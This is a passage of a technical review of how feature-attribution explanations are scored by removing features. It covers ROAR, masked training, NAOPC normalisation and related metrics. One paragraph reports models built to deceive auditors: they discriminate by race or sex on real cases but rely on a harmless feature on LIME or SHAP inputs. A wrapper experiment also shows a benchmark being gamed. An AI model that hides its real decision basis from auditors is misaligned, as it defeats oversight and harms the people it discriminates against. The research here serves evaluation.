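Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much these two effects can differ. They took ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs was right on 76.68% of intact test images but only 0.5% of damaged ones. New networks trained on damaged images were right on 63.53% of the damaged test images. The remaining 10% of pixels still held most of the information needed, so the original network failed mainly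 because it had never seen such images.

Removal tests have a serious problem, because an attribution could score well just by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues conclude that, without retraining the model, one cannot tell whether accuracy fell because the removed pixels were informative or because the image was damaged.

Hase and colleagues think this argument is incomplete. They say that for one trained model, the cause of a drop is clear, because the evaluator replaced some features and that changed the prediction. Training on data that included such damaged inputs would have produced a different model. They therefore base their own objection on what people take an explanation to mean.

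### Socially misaligned explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call explanations "socially misaligned" when they convey a different kind of information than people expect. Hase and colleagues apply the term to feature attributions and the metrics that score them. They suggest that people expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence, and not to depend on the network's random initial weights or the designer's choice of technical settings. But training data cannot teach a model how to respond to kinds of input it never contains, so these other factors have more influence on such inputs.

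One example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If the evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, every input becomes the same single mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so the model's output for this input depends largely on its initial weights and hyperparameters.

Suppose that two copies of this classifier, trained with different seeds, both give "brilliant" a 0.98 probability of being positive. For the lone mask token, one copy outputs 0.90 and the other 0.20. The comprehensiveness of the rationale "brilliant" is then 0.08 for the first copy and 0.78 for the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word. (These numbers are invented.)

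The example is extreme because the entire input is removed. If a long review is missing one word, the data should still constrain the output fairly well. Hase and colleagues support the more general claim with earlier findings that neural networks are sensitive to their initial weights, the order of the training data and other settings, even on familiar inputs.

### Training on masked inputs

One remedy, Counterfactual Training, is to include damaged inputs in the training data. For every training example, it adds a copy with the same label that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It made BERT much more robust to missing tokens, by up to 22.9 points of accuracy, and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing tokens.

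It also changed the scores of the explanations. The table gives LIME's scores, in percentage points of predicted probability, for ordinary models and for models with masked training:

| Dataset | Comp., ordinary | Comp., masked training | Suff., ordinary | Suff., masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 | 2.15 | −1.56 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 | −16.07 | −14.92 |
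| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 | −0.24 | 0.39 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 | −5.20 | −5.90 |

LIME's comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points on every dataset, while its sufficiency changed little except on SNLI. Hase and colleagues argue that ordinary models get better scores because it is easier to find a set of words that pushes their confidence to 0 or 1 when the resulting input is strange. They warn against preferring ordinary models for seeming "more easily explained".

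Masked training can also change how explanation methods rank. On SNLI, Anchors, which looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction, had a sufficiency of 11.93 on ordinary models, compared with 20.00 for LIME (lower is better). With masked training, LIME did better, scoring 27.08 to Anchors' 30.96.

However, these results do not show how much of an ordinary model's score is an artefact, because masked training also teaches a model to use whatever evidence is left. Such a model should lose less confidence when its best evidence is removed, so its comprehensiveness would fall even if strange inputs had never affected the score. The two kinds of model probably rely on their inputs in different ways, and each score may be accurate for its own model.

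Random masking also does not produce every kind of input that the metrics do. Removing the words that a good attribution ranks highest in a film review takes out nearly all the praise at once, which random masking rarely does. The masked copies used in training keep at most half of the tokens, while comprehensiveness here keeps at least half, so most of its inputs lie between those copies and the full texts used in training. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their method eliminates the influence of the seed.

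The main advantage of masked training is that evaluators can test the same model that people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) develops this idea with RoBERTa. It reports that fine-tuning on masked texts did not reduce performance on 16 datasets, and it uses a statistical test to check that masked inputs are no longer off-distribution. Masked training does not help explain a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model.

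### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different kind of retraining, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
3. In every image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour.
4. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged training images, five for each level of damage.
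5. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method, since it has found pixels that the new networks could not do without.

Testing explanations by removing features takes a lot of computing. One comparison of 18 methods on three image datasets tested both removing the pixels each method ranked highest and keeping them instead, which required 540 damaged versions of the datasets.

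The main control ranks pixels at random. A second control, the Sobel filter, ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge in the picture and ignores the network. These are the results on ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
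| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, with gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, with gradients | 10.41% |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. It did worse than random scores here, as did the other two basic methods. With only 10% of the pixels removed, however, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets. The last two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, add noise to the image 15 times and compute the gradients each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

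Without retraining, the basic methods had seemed to work, because removing the pixels they ranked highest quickly destroyed the original network's accuracy. On a collection of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found results similar to ROAR's. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP, the retrained network's accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

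### Whose importance does ROAR measure?

One objection to ROAR is that it tests different networks from the one the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues admit this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. The result is harder to interpret if accuracy does not fall. They acknowledge that the model may have ignored the removed inputs, or that other inputs may contain the same information.

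Redundant features can make ROAR give a correct attribution the worst possible score. Suppose a table lists everyone's height in both centimetres and inches, a model reads only the centimetres, and an attribution correctly identifies them as the feature the model uses. When ROAR removes the centimetres and trains a new model, that model learns to use the inches, and accuracy stays the same. For algorithms that explicitly select features, Hooker and colleagues recommend first masking the inputs that the model is known to ignore. This would solve the problem here, but for most networks nobody knows which inputs those are.

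They also checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative. For each case, they drew a signal z and a shared noise term η, and generated the features and the label as follows:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, and y = 1 if z > 0

Here a and d are fixed lists of 16 numbers, ε is separate noise for each feature, and only the first four entries of a are non-zero. The researchers fitted a linear model and tried the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the four informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gave a useless ranking a good score.

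The fitted model relies on the uninformative features. With enough data, the best weights are proportional to a − c·d, where c = (a·d) ÷ (d·d + 0.01). For the 12 uninformative features, a is zero, so their weights are proportional to −c·d, which is generally nonzero. The model uses these features to cancel the shared noise η, just as the jam factory uses the weight of the empty jar. When the evaluator removes them, the noise remains and the predictions get worse. A retrained model can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features in new proportions. The ranking is wrong about the data, but the drop without retraining correctly reflects what the original model relied on. ROAR gives the expected answer here because it tests how much information about the label remains in the data.

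*GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction in general terms, saying that AOPC measures a particular model while ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

### Holes with a shape

A ROAR score can also depend on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing parts of bird photographs, neither of which used any information about the network. One removed scattered pixels at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same area. With half of the image removed, accuracy after retraining was 70.99% for scattered pixels and 28.15% for rectangles. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can reconstruct much of what scattered holes hide, but a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

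SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed best in the ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed widely scattered pixels. The random control also removed scattered pixels, so a method might beat it partly by removing compact regions. This weakens the case for the two methods, and random rectangles would have been a harder test.

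Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of several methods before ranking the pixels. The blur used only the map, not the image or the network, so by the data processing inequality it could not add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing filter improved it in 74. With ROAD, a variant of ROAR, the counts were 78 and 76 out of 81. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD followed concerns about filling removed pixels with a fixed value.

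They also prove that a ROAR score can improve while the attribution loses all its information about the model. In one example, the data are two fair coin tosses, and the label is the result of the first. The original attribution ranks either the first or the second coin highest, depending on the model. When it ranks the second coin highest, ROAR removes that coin, and the label can still be read from the first. An attribution that always ranks the first coin highest contains no information about the model, but it gets the best possible ROAR score because the remaining coin is useless for predicting the label.

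The results mean that a better ROAR score is not by itself evidence of a more faithful attribution. However, the theorem does not prove that blurring makes real attributions worse. Blurring may remove noise from a map, just as averaging several noisy measurements often gives a better estimate even though it adds no information.

Holes can also cause errors in the opposite direction. If an attribution method marks the outline of each bird, the hole is shaped like the bird, and the retrained network can learn to recognize species from the holes. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good attribution look poor. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) give this problem, known as information leakage, as a reason not to retrain on images masked according to the attributions.

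### A wrapper that detects missing words

If a model's behaviour on damaged inputs is independent of its behaviour on normal ones, someone can change the first without touching the second. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this with ERASER's metrics. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.)

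They put a second classifier in front of an ordinary BERT model. This detector learned to distinguish full reviews from rationales on their own and from reviews with the rationale removed, and to tell which class the model had originally predicted. For a full review, the wrapped model passes on the original model's output. For a rationale alone, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1. If the rationale is missing, it gives that class a probability of 0. The rationale was always the top-scored 10% of the tokens, and each attribution method had its own detector. On film reviews, this is what happened to comprehensiveness:

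| Source of the rationale | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The models' F1 score, a measure of how well they classify, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Even when a random tenth of the words was deleted, the detector was right 85% of the time on film reviews, because the deletions left recognizable damage. Sufficiency improved less, because the original model was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the rationale.

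The experiment shows that comprehensiveness can change greatly even when the explanation and the model's handling of full reviews stay the same. A wrapped model with random explanations scores 0.65, well above the 0.38 of LIME on the original model. A high score therefore cannot show on its own that an explanation is faithful to how the model processes normal inputs. It also gives no reason to prefer one model to another, since the two models in each row classify equally well and have the same explanations. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not suitable as benchmarks, because working to improve a score on a good benchmark should lead to real progress.

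The experiment does not prove that ordinary models behave this way, because its detector of missing words was trained deliberately. The change from 0.01 to 0.65 does not measure the size of the error in an unmodified model. The experiment also does not show that comparisons between methods on one ordinary model are wrong. In the column for the original model, LIME does better than attention and random words do worst, as in ERASER. The last column does not rank the methods, because each wrapped score belongs to a different model.

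Comprehensiveness correctly measures the collapse in the wrapped model's output when those words are removed, but it doesn't measure why the model judged the full review as it did. On a full review, the wrapped model uses the original network's computation, in which random words have almost no special importance.

### A separate evaluator or a retrained copy

Another response is to leave the original model unchanged and score explanations with a second model. EVAL-X trains this evaluator on randomly masked texts and their correct labels. An explanation scores well if the evaluator can predict the right label from the highlighted words alone. This is meant to catch systems that use highlighting as a code for the label, such as marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

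Hsia and colleagues got high scores from the evaluator, EVAL-X, using simple word counts. Their method takes only the predicted label from the model and highlights the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten highlighted words, the evaluator was right on 83.7% of film reviews, and with 100 words on 92.4%, almost the same as the model's own 92.5%. EVAL-X gives high scores to words that are good evidence for the label, whether or not the model used them. Hase and colleagues had already objected that scores from a separate evaluator may not reflect faithfulness to the original model.

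Zheng and colleagues stay closer to the original model. They copy it and continue training the copy on inputs from which they have randomly removed up to a fixed share of the features. To score an attribution, they remove a random subset of its top features, never exceeding that share, and measure how the copy's accuracy changes, averaging over many draws. The copy is therefore tested only on amounts of removal that its training covered. The training doesn't use the attributions, which reduces the leakage problem and allows one copy to be used to score every method.

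A test of F-Fidelity replaced more and more of a reasonable attribution with noise, in five steps, which gives an order that a good metric should recover. The attributions came from applying Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, to small photographs. With the signs arranged so that 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse, the rank correlation was −0.81 for ordinary removal, −0.99 for ROAR and 0.60 for F-Fidelity. Ordinary removal and ROAR thus ranked the noisier attributions higher. When the top pixels were kept instead of removed, every metric got the order right.

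For text, Zheng and colleagues found that ordinary removal recovered the order almost perfectly, and they recommend the simpler metrics where models cope well with missing features. Hase and colleagues' text models got quite different scores after masked training, but the two findings can both hold because Zheng and colleagues tested whether a metric can rank explanations of one model that differ greatly in quality. A metric can do this even if the size of its scores depends on how the model was trained, or if it can't separate two good methods. The text results suggest that strange inputs are a smaller problem for coarse comparisons on a single text model than the image results imply.

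### Scoring without altered inputs

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid damaged inputs entirely. They argue that a score should depend on the case and on the model, but not on how the model behaves away from realistic data. Their method, AXE, works on tables of data and models with yes-or-no outputs:

1. Take one case and the top few features from its explanation.
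2. Find the most similar other cases, comparing them on those features only.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case and report how often the prediction is right.

If the explanation names the right features, cases that agree on them should get the same verdict from the model.

One test of AXE used models built to deceive auditors. These models discriminate by race or sex on real cases, but switch to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generate. A good metric should score an explanation that names the protected attribute higher than one that names the harmless feature. AXE did so in all ten comparisons. PGI, which disturbs the features ranked most important, failed in three, and PGU, which disturbs the unimportant ones, failed in seven. For one loan-approval model, AXE gave the correct explanation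 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while PGI scored the false one higher, at 0.148 against 0.032.

The test suits AXE well because a single feature determines the deceptive models' outputs on real cases. AXE would do worse when features work only in combination. For example, a model that classifies jars by whether they contain more than 100 grams of jam must use the weight of the empty jar, but that weight alone doesn't help predict the output. An explanation that ranked it first would therefore do no better than guessing from the overall share of yes and no outputs.

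AXE uses only a model's outputs on real cases, so it must give any explanation the same score for two models that agree on all of those cases. This is the method's main strength, because it protects AXE from wrappers and deceptive models, but it also creates a more basic limitation. If the data record the same measurement in centimetres and in inches, AXE cannot tell a model that uses the centimetres column from one that uses the inches column. Telling them apart requires changing one column without the other, and in the real data the two always change together.

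### What each remedy gives up

| Approach | What produces the score | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | The original model, on damaged inputs | Protection against reactions to strange inputs |
| Masked training | A model trained to handle missing features | Use on existing models, and sometimes a little accuracy |
| ROAR | New models trained on damaged data | The original model, scores for single explanations, and much computing time |
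| EVAL-X | A separate model trained on masked inputs | The original model |
| F-Fidelity | A further-trained copy | The original model in part, and tests that remove large shares of the input |
| AXE | The original model's outputs on real cases | The effect of changing one feature alone, and use on text or images |

Masked training is the most attractive choice for a text or image model still in development, because evaluators can then test the same model that people use. It offers no protection if the developer later adds a wrapper, so an outside auditor would need to control or verify the training.

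Evaluators can start by removing random features from an existing model's inputs and measuring how far accuracy falls, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. If it barely falls, they can reasonably use ordinary removal to compare attribution methods on that model, preferably with more than one kind of replacement. If it falls sharply, comparing the methods on a copy trained on masked inputs will probably give a more reliable ranking, but evaluators then have to show that the copy relies on the same features as the original.

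## Why raw scores cannot rank architectures

Removal scores can help an evaluator choose between attribution methods for one model, if that model handles missing features well. Many researchers also use them to compare models. They design a new architecture or training procedure and apply the same attribution method to the new model and an ordinary one. If the new model has a comprehensiveness of, say, 0.60 and the ordinary one 0.40, they conclude that the new model's explanations are more faithful.

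That conclusion follows only if nothing but the accuracy of the explanations could have produced the gap. But the score also depends on the model's confidence, how many features it uses and how it combines them, even if every attribution is exactly right.

### One set of rationales, four models

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, scored the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, using six datasets and four kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and RoBERTa. The passages were the same for every model, so differences in the scores could not come from the attribution method.

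RoBERTa was the most accurate model. But on five of the six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or the random forest, meaning that RoBERTa lost more confidence when it saw only the marked words. Comprehensiveness, however, was higher for RoBERTa, at between 0.3 and 0.5, and very low for the two simpler models.

An unsure model has less confidence to lose, which could explain both why sufficiency favours the simpler models and why comprehensiveness favours RoBERTa. Suppose logistic regression gives its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one. Few rationales will make it lose much more than 0.10, so its sufficiency looks good and its comprehensiveness looks poor. A model that starts at 0.99 can lose far more on both tests. The annotators' words might really be a better explanation of the simpler models,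 which could account for the sufficiency scores, but this is less likely because comprehensiveness favours RoBERTa.

### The null difference

Carton and colleagues call the gap between a model's output on the full input and on an empty input the *null difference*. It depends on the balance of classes in the data, on the model's built-in preference for some classes and on how confident its probabilities are. They use it to rescale both measures. In ERASER's convention, their formulas amount to:

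normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

normalised sufficiency = sufficiency ÷ null difference

(Carton and colleagues subtract the second ratio from 1, so that higher is better, and keep both scores between 0 and 1.) Both formulas express a loss of confidence as a share of what the model loses when the whole text disappears. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B |
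|---|---|---|
| Probability with the full text | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with an empty text | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Null difference | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Probability without the rationale | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Model B is biased towards the predicted class whatever the input, so removing the rationale can hardly change its output. Model A ranks above Model B on the raw score but below it on the normalised score.

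Normalising changed several of the results for RoBERTa. In a dataset of comments on Wikipedia edits, annotators had highlighted personal attacks, so harmless comments had almost nothing highlighted. Those nearly empty rationales had seemed highly sufficient because RoBERTa predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. After normalisation, they were barely more informative than no rationale at all. In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, removing the rationale had seemed to matter more for "refutes" verdicts than for "supports" verdicts, but this difference largely disappeared after normalisation. On film reviews and the reading test MultiRC, however, comprehensiveness still differed between the classes.

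The null difference is an unreliable baseline. If it is close to zero, small errors in the numerator change the ratio a lot, and if it is zero, the ratio is undefined. An empty text is also a very unusual input, and the model's output for it may depend on the random seed.

The scores also depend on when developers stop training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its normalised scores kept fluctuating. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness did not peak when accuracy did. Carton and colleagues warn that such fluctuations could determine the result of a comparison between models. They also found that a model can lose confidence without losing accuracy. When they gave RoBERTa only the rationales on MultiRC, its confidence in its original predictions fell by about 0.15, but its accuracy rose.

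Later researchers have also used the normalised measures within one model. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) proposed choosing, for each text, the attribution method whose rationale changes the output most when removed. The paper evaluated this on one model per dataset, with a zeroed-out input in place of the empty text. Dividing every method's comprehensiveness by the same null difference leaves their order unchanged on a single text (unless the limits of 0 and 1 create a tie), but it can reverse their order when scores are averaged over several texts. Suppose the null difference is 0.9 for one text and 0.1 for another. One method has raw comprehensiveness scores of 0.60 and 0.02, and a second has 0.50 and 0.08. The first method has the higher raw average, 0.31 against 0.29, but the lower normalised average, 0.43 against 0.68.

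### Correct attributions with unequal scores

Rescaling by the null difference corrects for a model's preference for certain classes, but not for the number of features it uses. Edin and colleagues show why this number matters with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. For such simple models, the weights are the correct attribution.

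| Weights | Falls as the top features go, one by one | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The explanations of the two models are equally accurate, but the second model scores better on both measures. It relies mostly on one feature, so its output drops sharply as soon as that feature is removed.

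Even a wrong attribution for the second model can score higher than the right one for the first. The order x3, x1, x2, x4 correctly puts x3 at the top but wrongly ranks x1, which has a weight of zero, second. The falls are then 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, so comprehensiveness is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the first model's right attribution.

Neither of the simpler corrections helps here. Removing all the features lowers both models' outputs from 1 to 0, so the null difference is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. Dividing each score by the average score of a random order, which is 0.625 in both models, gives ratios of 1.2 and 1.44, so the second model still ranks higher.

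The way a model combines its features matters as well. Edin and colleagues compare a model that outputs 0.7 if x1 *or* x2 is present, plus 0.3 if x3 *or* x4 is present, with a model that replaces each "or" with "and". They calculated the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can produce. For an evaluator who removes the top-ranked features first, these are the worst and best possible comprehensiveness:

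| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The score ranges of the OR and AND models do not overlap. The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, while the best possible ranking for the OR model scores 0.60. An evaluator who compared the two models by raw comprehensiveness would therefore prefer the AND model's explanations even if they were as bad as possible. An evaluator who used raw sufficiency would prefer the OR model's explanations, regardless of their quality.

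Confidence alone can also change the scores. If a two-class model's logits differ by 2 on the full text and by 0 without the rationale, removing the rationale lowers the predicted class's probability from 0.88 to 0.50, so comprehensiveness is 0.38. Doubling all the model's logits doesn't change its decisions or the relative size of each feature's effect on the logits, but the probability now falls from 0.98 to 0.50 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.48.

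Sufficiency also improves. If the rationale alone preserves half of the gap between the logits, the loss of confidence is 0.15 in the original model and 0.10 in the doubled one. Dividing each loss by the model's null difference does not correct this, since the results are 0.39 and 0.21. A developer could therefore improve both scores by multiplying the logits, without improving the explanations.

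### Rescaling by the best and worst order

Edin and colleagues propose a normalised score, NAOPC, which places an AOPC score between the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can reach for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) ÷ (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The displayed equation instead subtracts the *highest* AOPC in the numerator, presumably by mistake, since no score could then be above zero. Both linear models now get a comprehensiveness of 1 for their correct attributions. The faulty attribution that scored 0.80 now gets (0.80 − 0.35) ÷ (0.90 − 0.35), or 0.82, so it no longer scores higher than a correct one.

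Finding the exact limits requires checking every order of removal, and 12 words already have 479,001,600 orders. The paper therefore uses beam search, the same kind of step-by-step search that Zhou and Shah used. At each step, one search keeps the B partial orders with the largest total falls to estimate the highest AOPC, and a second keeps those with the smallest to estimate the lowest. With B = 5, the rankings of models and methods on short texts were nearly identical to those from an exhaustive search.

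The search may still miss the true limits on longer texts, so an attribution could score above 1 or below 0. To guard against this, Edin and colleagues double the beam size B until the limits stop changing. A beam size of 5 was enough for most datasets, but the models that sort AG-News articles by topic needed 1,000. They speculate that these models respond only when several words are removed together, which a narrow search can miss.

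For a text of N features, an ordinary AOPC score takes N runs of the model, while a beam search of width B takes on the order of B × N² runs. For BERT, with a beam width of 5, a text of 100 features took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. A thousand texts of that length would take about a week. However, the evaluator needs to find the limits only once for each model and dataset, because the same limits apply to every attribution method.

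### What normalisation changed for twelve language models

Edin and colleagues tested NAOPC on twelve publicly available language models with eight attribution methods. Six of the models classify sentiment, with one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of three datasets (Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and the film-review sentences of SST-2). Three more classify news articles, and the other three predict whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

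On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. This is good evidence that the limits vary between real networks, but it does not show that architecture causes the difference, because the models also had different training data. The first was a RoBERTa trained on IMDB, so it was tested on a kind of review it had not been trained on, while the second was a BERT trained on Yelp.

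The researchers then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much normalisation changed the rankings. A value of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means as many pairs swapped places as kept their order.

| Dataset | Models, comp. | Methods, comp. | Models, suff. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
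| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, the ranking of models changed more than the ranking of attribution methods. The difference was largest for comprehensiveness on AG-News, where the correlation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.25 means more than a third of model pairs swapped places. All three AG-News models were trained on the same data, so this result is more direct evidence about architecture than the contrast on Yelp.

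Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception to the pattern that the paper describes as consistent across all datasets. Normalisation changed the ranking of methods there but left the ranking of models unchanged. On the three sentiment datasets, comprehensiveness also ranked the models similarly before and after normalisation, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. The results for AG-News and SNLI come from only three models each, so swapping two adjacent models is enough to lower the correlation from 1 to 0.33. The experiment therefore shows that raw rankings of models *can* be badly wrong, but it does not show that they usually are.

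Normalisation mattered more on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that models ignore most of the words in a long text, so most removals change nothing and the average moves towards the best possible score. For example, if we add 96 features that neither of the two linear models uses, and rank them last, the comprehensiveness of the correct attributions becomes 0.990 and 0.996, and the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006. The gap would be larger with ERASER's five cut-offs, which give more weight to the top of the ranking and would produce average scores of 0.88 and 0.94.

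Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores in every comparison between models, even models with the same architecture that differ only in their random seed. They consider it unnecessary when comparing attribution methods on a single model, though they add that they did not test enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

### Studies that ranked models

The paper lists eleven studies from leading machine learning venues that compared AOPC scores between models. Some presented new ways to make text classifiers easier to explain. Chen and Ji (2020) had a classifier learn which words to mask, Sekhon and colleagues (2023) added a layer that represents interactions between words, and Li and colleagues (2023) trained for robustness to get more faithful explanations. A procedure that teaches a classifier to ignore most words may well raise comprehensiveness for the same reason that the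 second linear model outscores the first.

Edin and colleagues write that these studies "may need to be re-evaluated". This caution is fair, because they did not recalculate any of the published results. A new model may have allowed more accurate explanations, but a higher raw score is not enough to show that it did. The same is true of the recent comparison by Tropeano and colleagues between pruned and unpruned language models.

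The criticism also applies to some of the eleven studies more than others. In one of them, a paper on masked training, Hase and colleagues themselves warned against preferring ordinary models because they scored better. Another, *EvalAttAI* (2023) by Nielsen and colleagues, compares an ordinary image network with a robustly trained one and a Bayesian one. Nielsen and colleagues rescaled the accuracies so that random removal always scored 1, rather than relying on raw scores alone. This equalizes the baselines but not the best possible scores, as the two linear models show. They also found that the attribution methods that did best when the evaluator deleted pixels could do worst when the evaluator put pixels back.

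Some studies include several kinds of model without ranking them. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets. They reported faithfulness only for the three kinds pooled together, grouping the results by how well each model classified, in steps of five percentage points.

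Those groups still contain different models and datasets, so comparing their raw scores raises the same problem. Selectivity, one of the metrics, is measured by removing features in order of importance, and lower scores are better. Its average was between roughly 0.44 and 0.64 in most groups but about 0.3 for the most accurate models. By the paper's definition, this lower average should mean that the explanations matched these models better, but the paper's discussion treats it as a sign that removing features changed these models' output less.

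Neither interpretation is safe, because the datasets had between 2 and 8 classes. A model with no information would give each class a probability of about 0.5 with two classes and 0.125 with eight, so the output can fall much further in some datasets than in others, however good the explanation is. Pereira and colleagues conclude more cautiously that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the dataset than on predictive performance.

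### What normalisation leaves unsolved

NAOPC still has the problem of off-distribution inputs, because both its limits come from texts with words missing. The search for those limits may make the problem worse, because it selects the removal orders that produce the most extreme outputs. Some of these outputs may be extreme only because the model reacts erratically to strange text. An attribution that ranks the words correctly would then score below an upper limit that has little to do with the model's normal behaviour.

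The token that replaces removed words can also differ between architectures. BERT has a mask token, but GPT-2 does not, so Edin and colleagues used GPT-2's end-of-text token instead. They suspect that such tokens in the middle of a sentence quickly push the input off-distribution, so that removing even an unimportant word changes the output.

NAOPC also measures how close an attribution comes to the best order for removing features, which may not be the best account of how much each feature contributed. SHAP, with absent features as the baseline, gives the four features of both the OR and the AND model scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. These scores are sensible because the features in each pair play the same role. This ranking has a perfect normalised comprehensiveness of 1 for the OR model, but 0.73 for the AND model, where the best order removes one feature from each pair first. Its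 normalised sufficiency, where 0 is best, is 0 for the AND model and 0.27 for the OR model. Which model seems better explained therefore still depends on the measure, even though normalising has made the scales equal.

Normalisation also does not entirely remove the effect of the model's confidence. Suppose three words add 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to the gap between the logits, and an attribution mistakenly ranks the second word above the first. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.79. If we double all the logits, the score rises to 0.89, although the attribution contains the same mistake and the model makes the same decisions.

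Finally, the score is uninformative when the limits are close together. In a model that gives all four features a weight of 0.25, every order of removal produces an AOPC of 0.625, so the formula divides zero by zero. An undefined result seems reasonable here, since there is no right order to find. But if the weights differ slightly, a trivial error in the ranking could move the score from 1 to 0.

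These difficulties make it hard to interpret the gaps that remain after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, all eight attribution methods had substantially higher comprehensiveness for the BERT model trained on IMDB than for the corresponding RoBERTa model. With the best method, DecompX, which traces contributions through every component of the network, the normalised scores were 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may fit the methods' assumptions less well, such as that features contribute independently, but say this needs further research.

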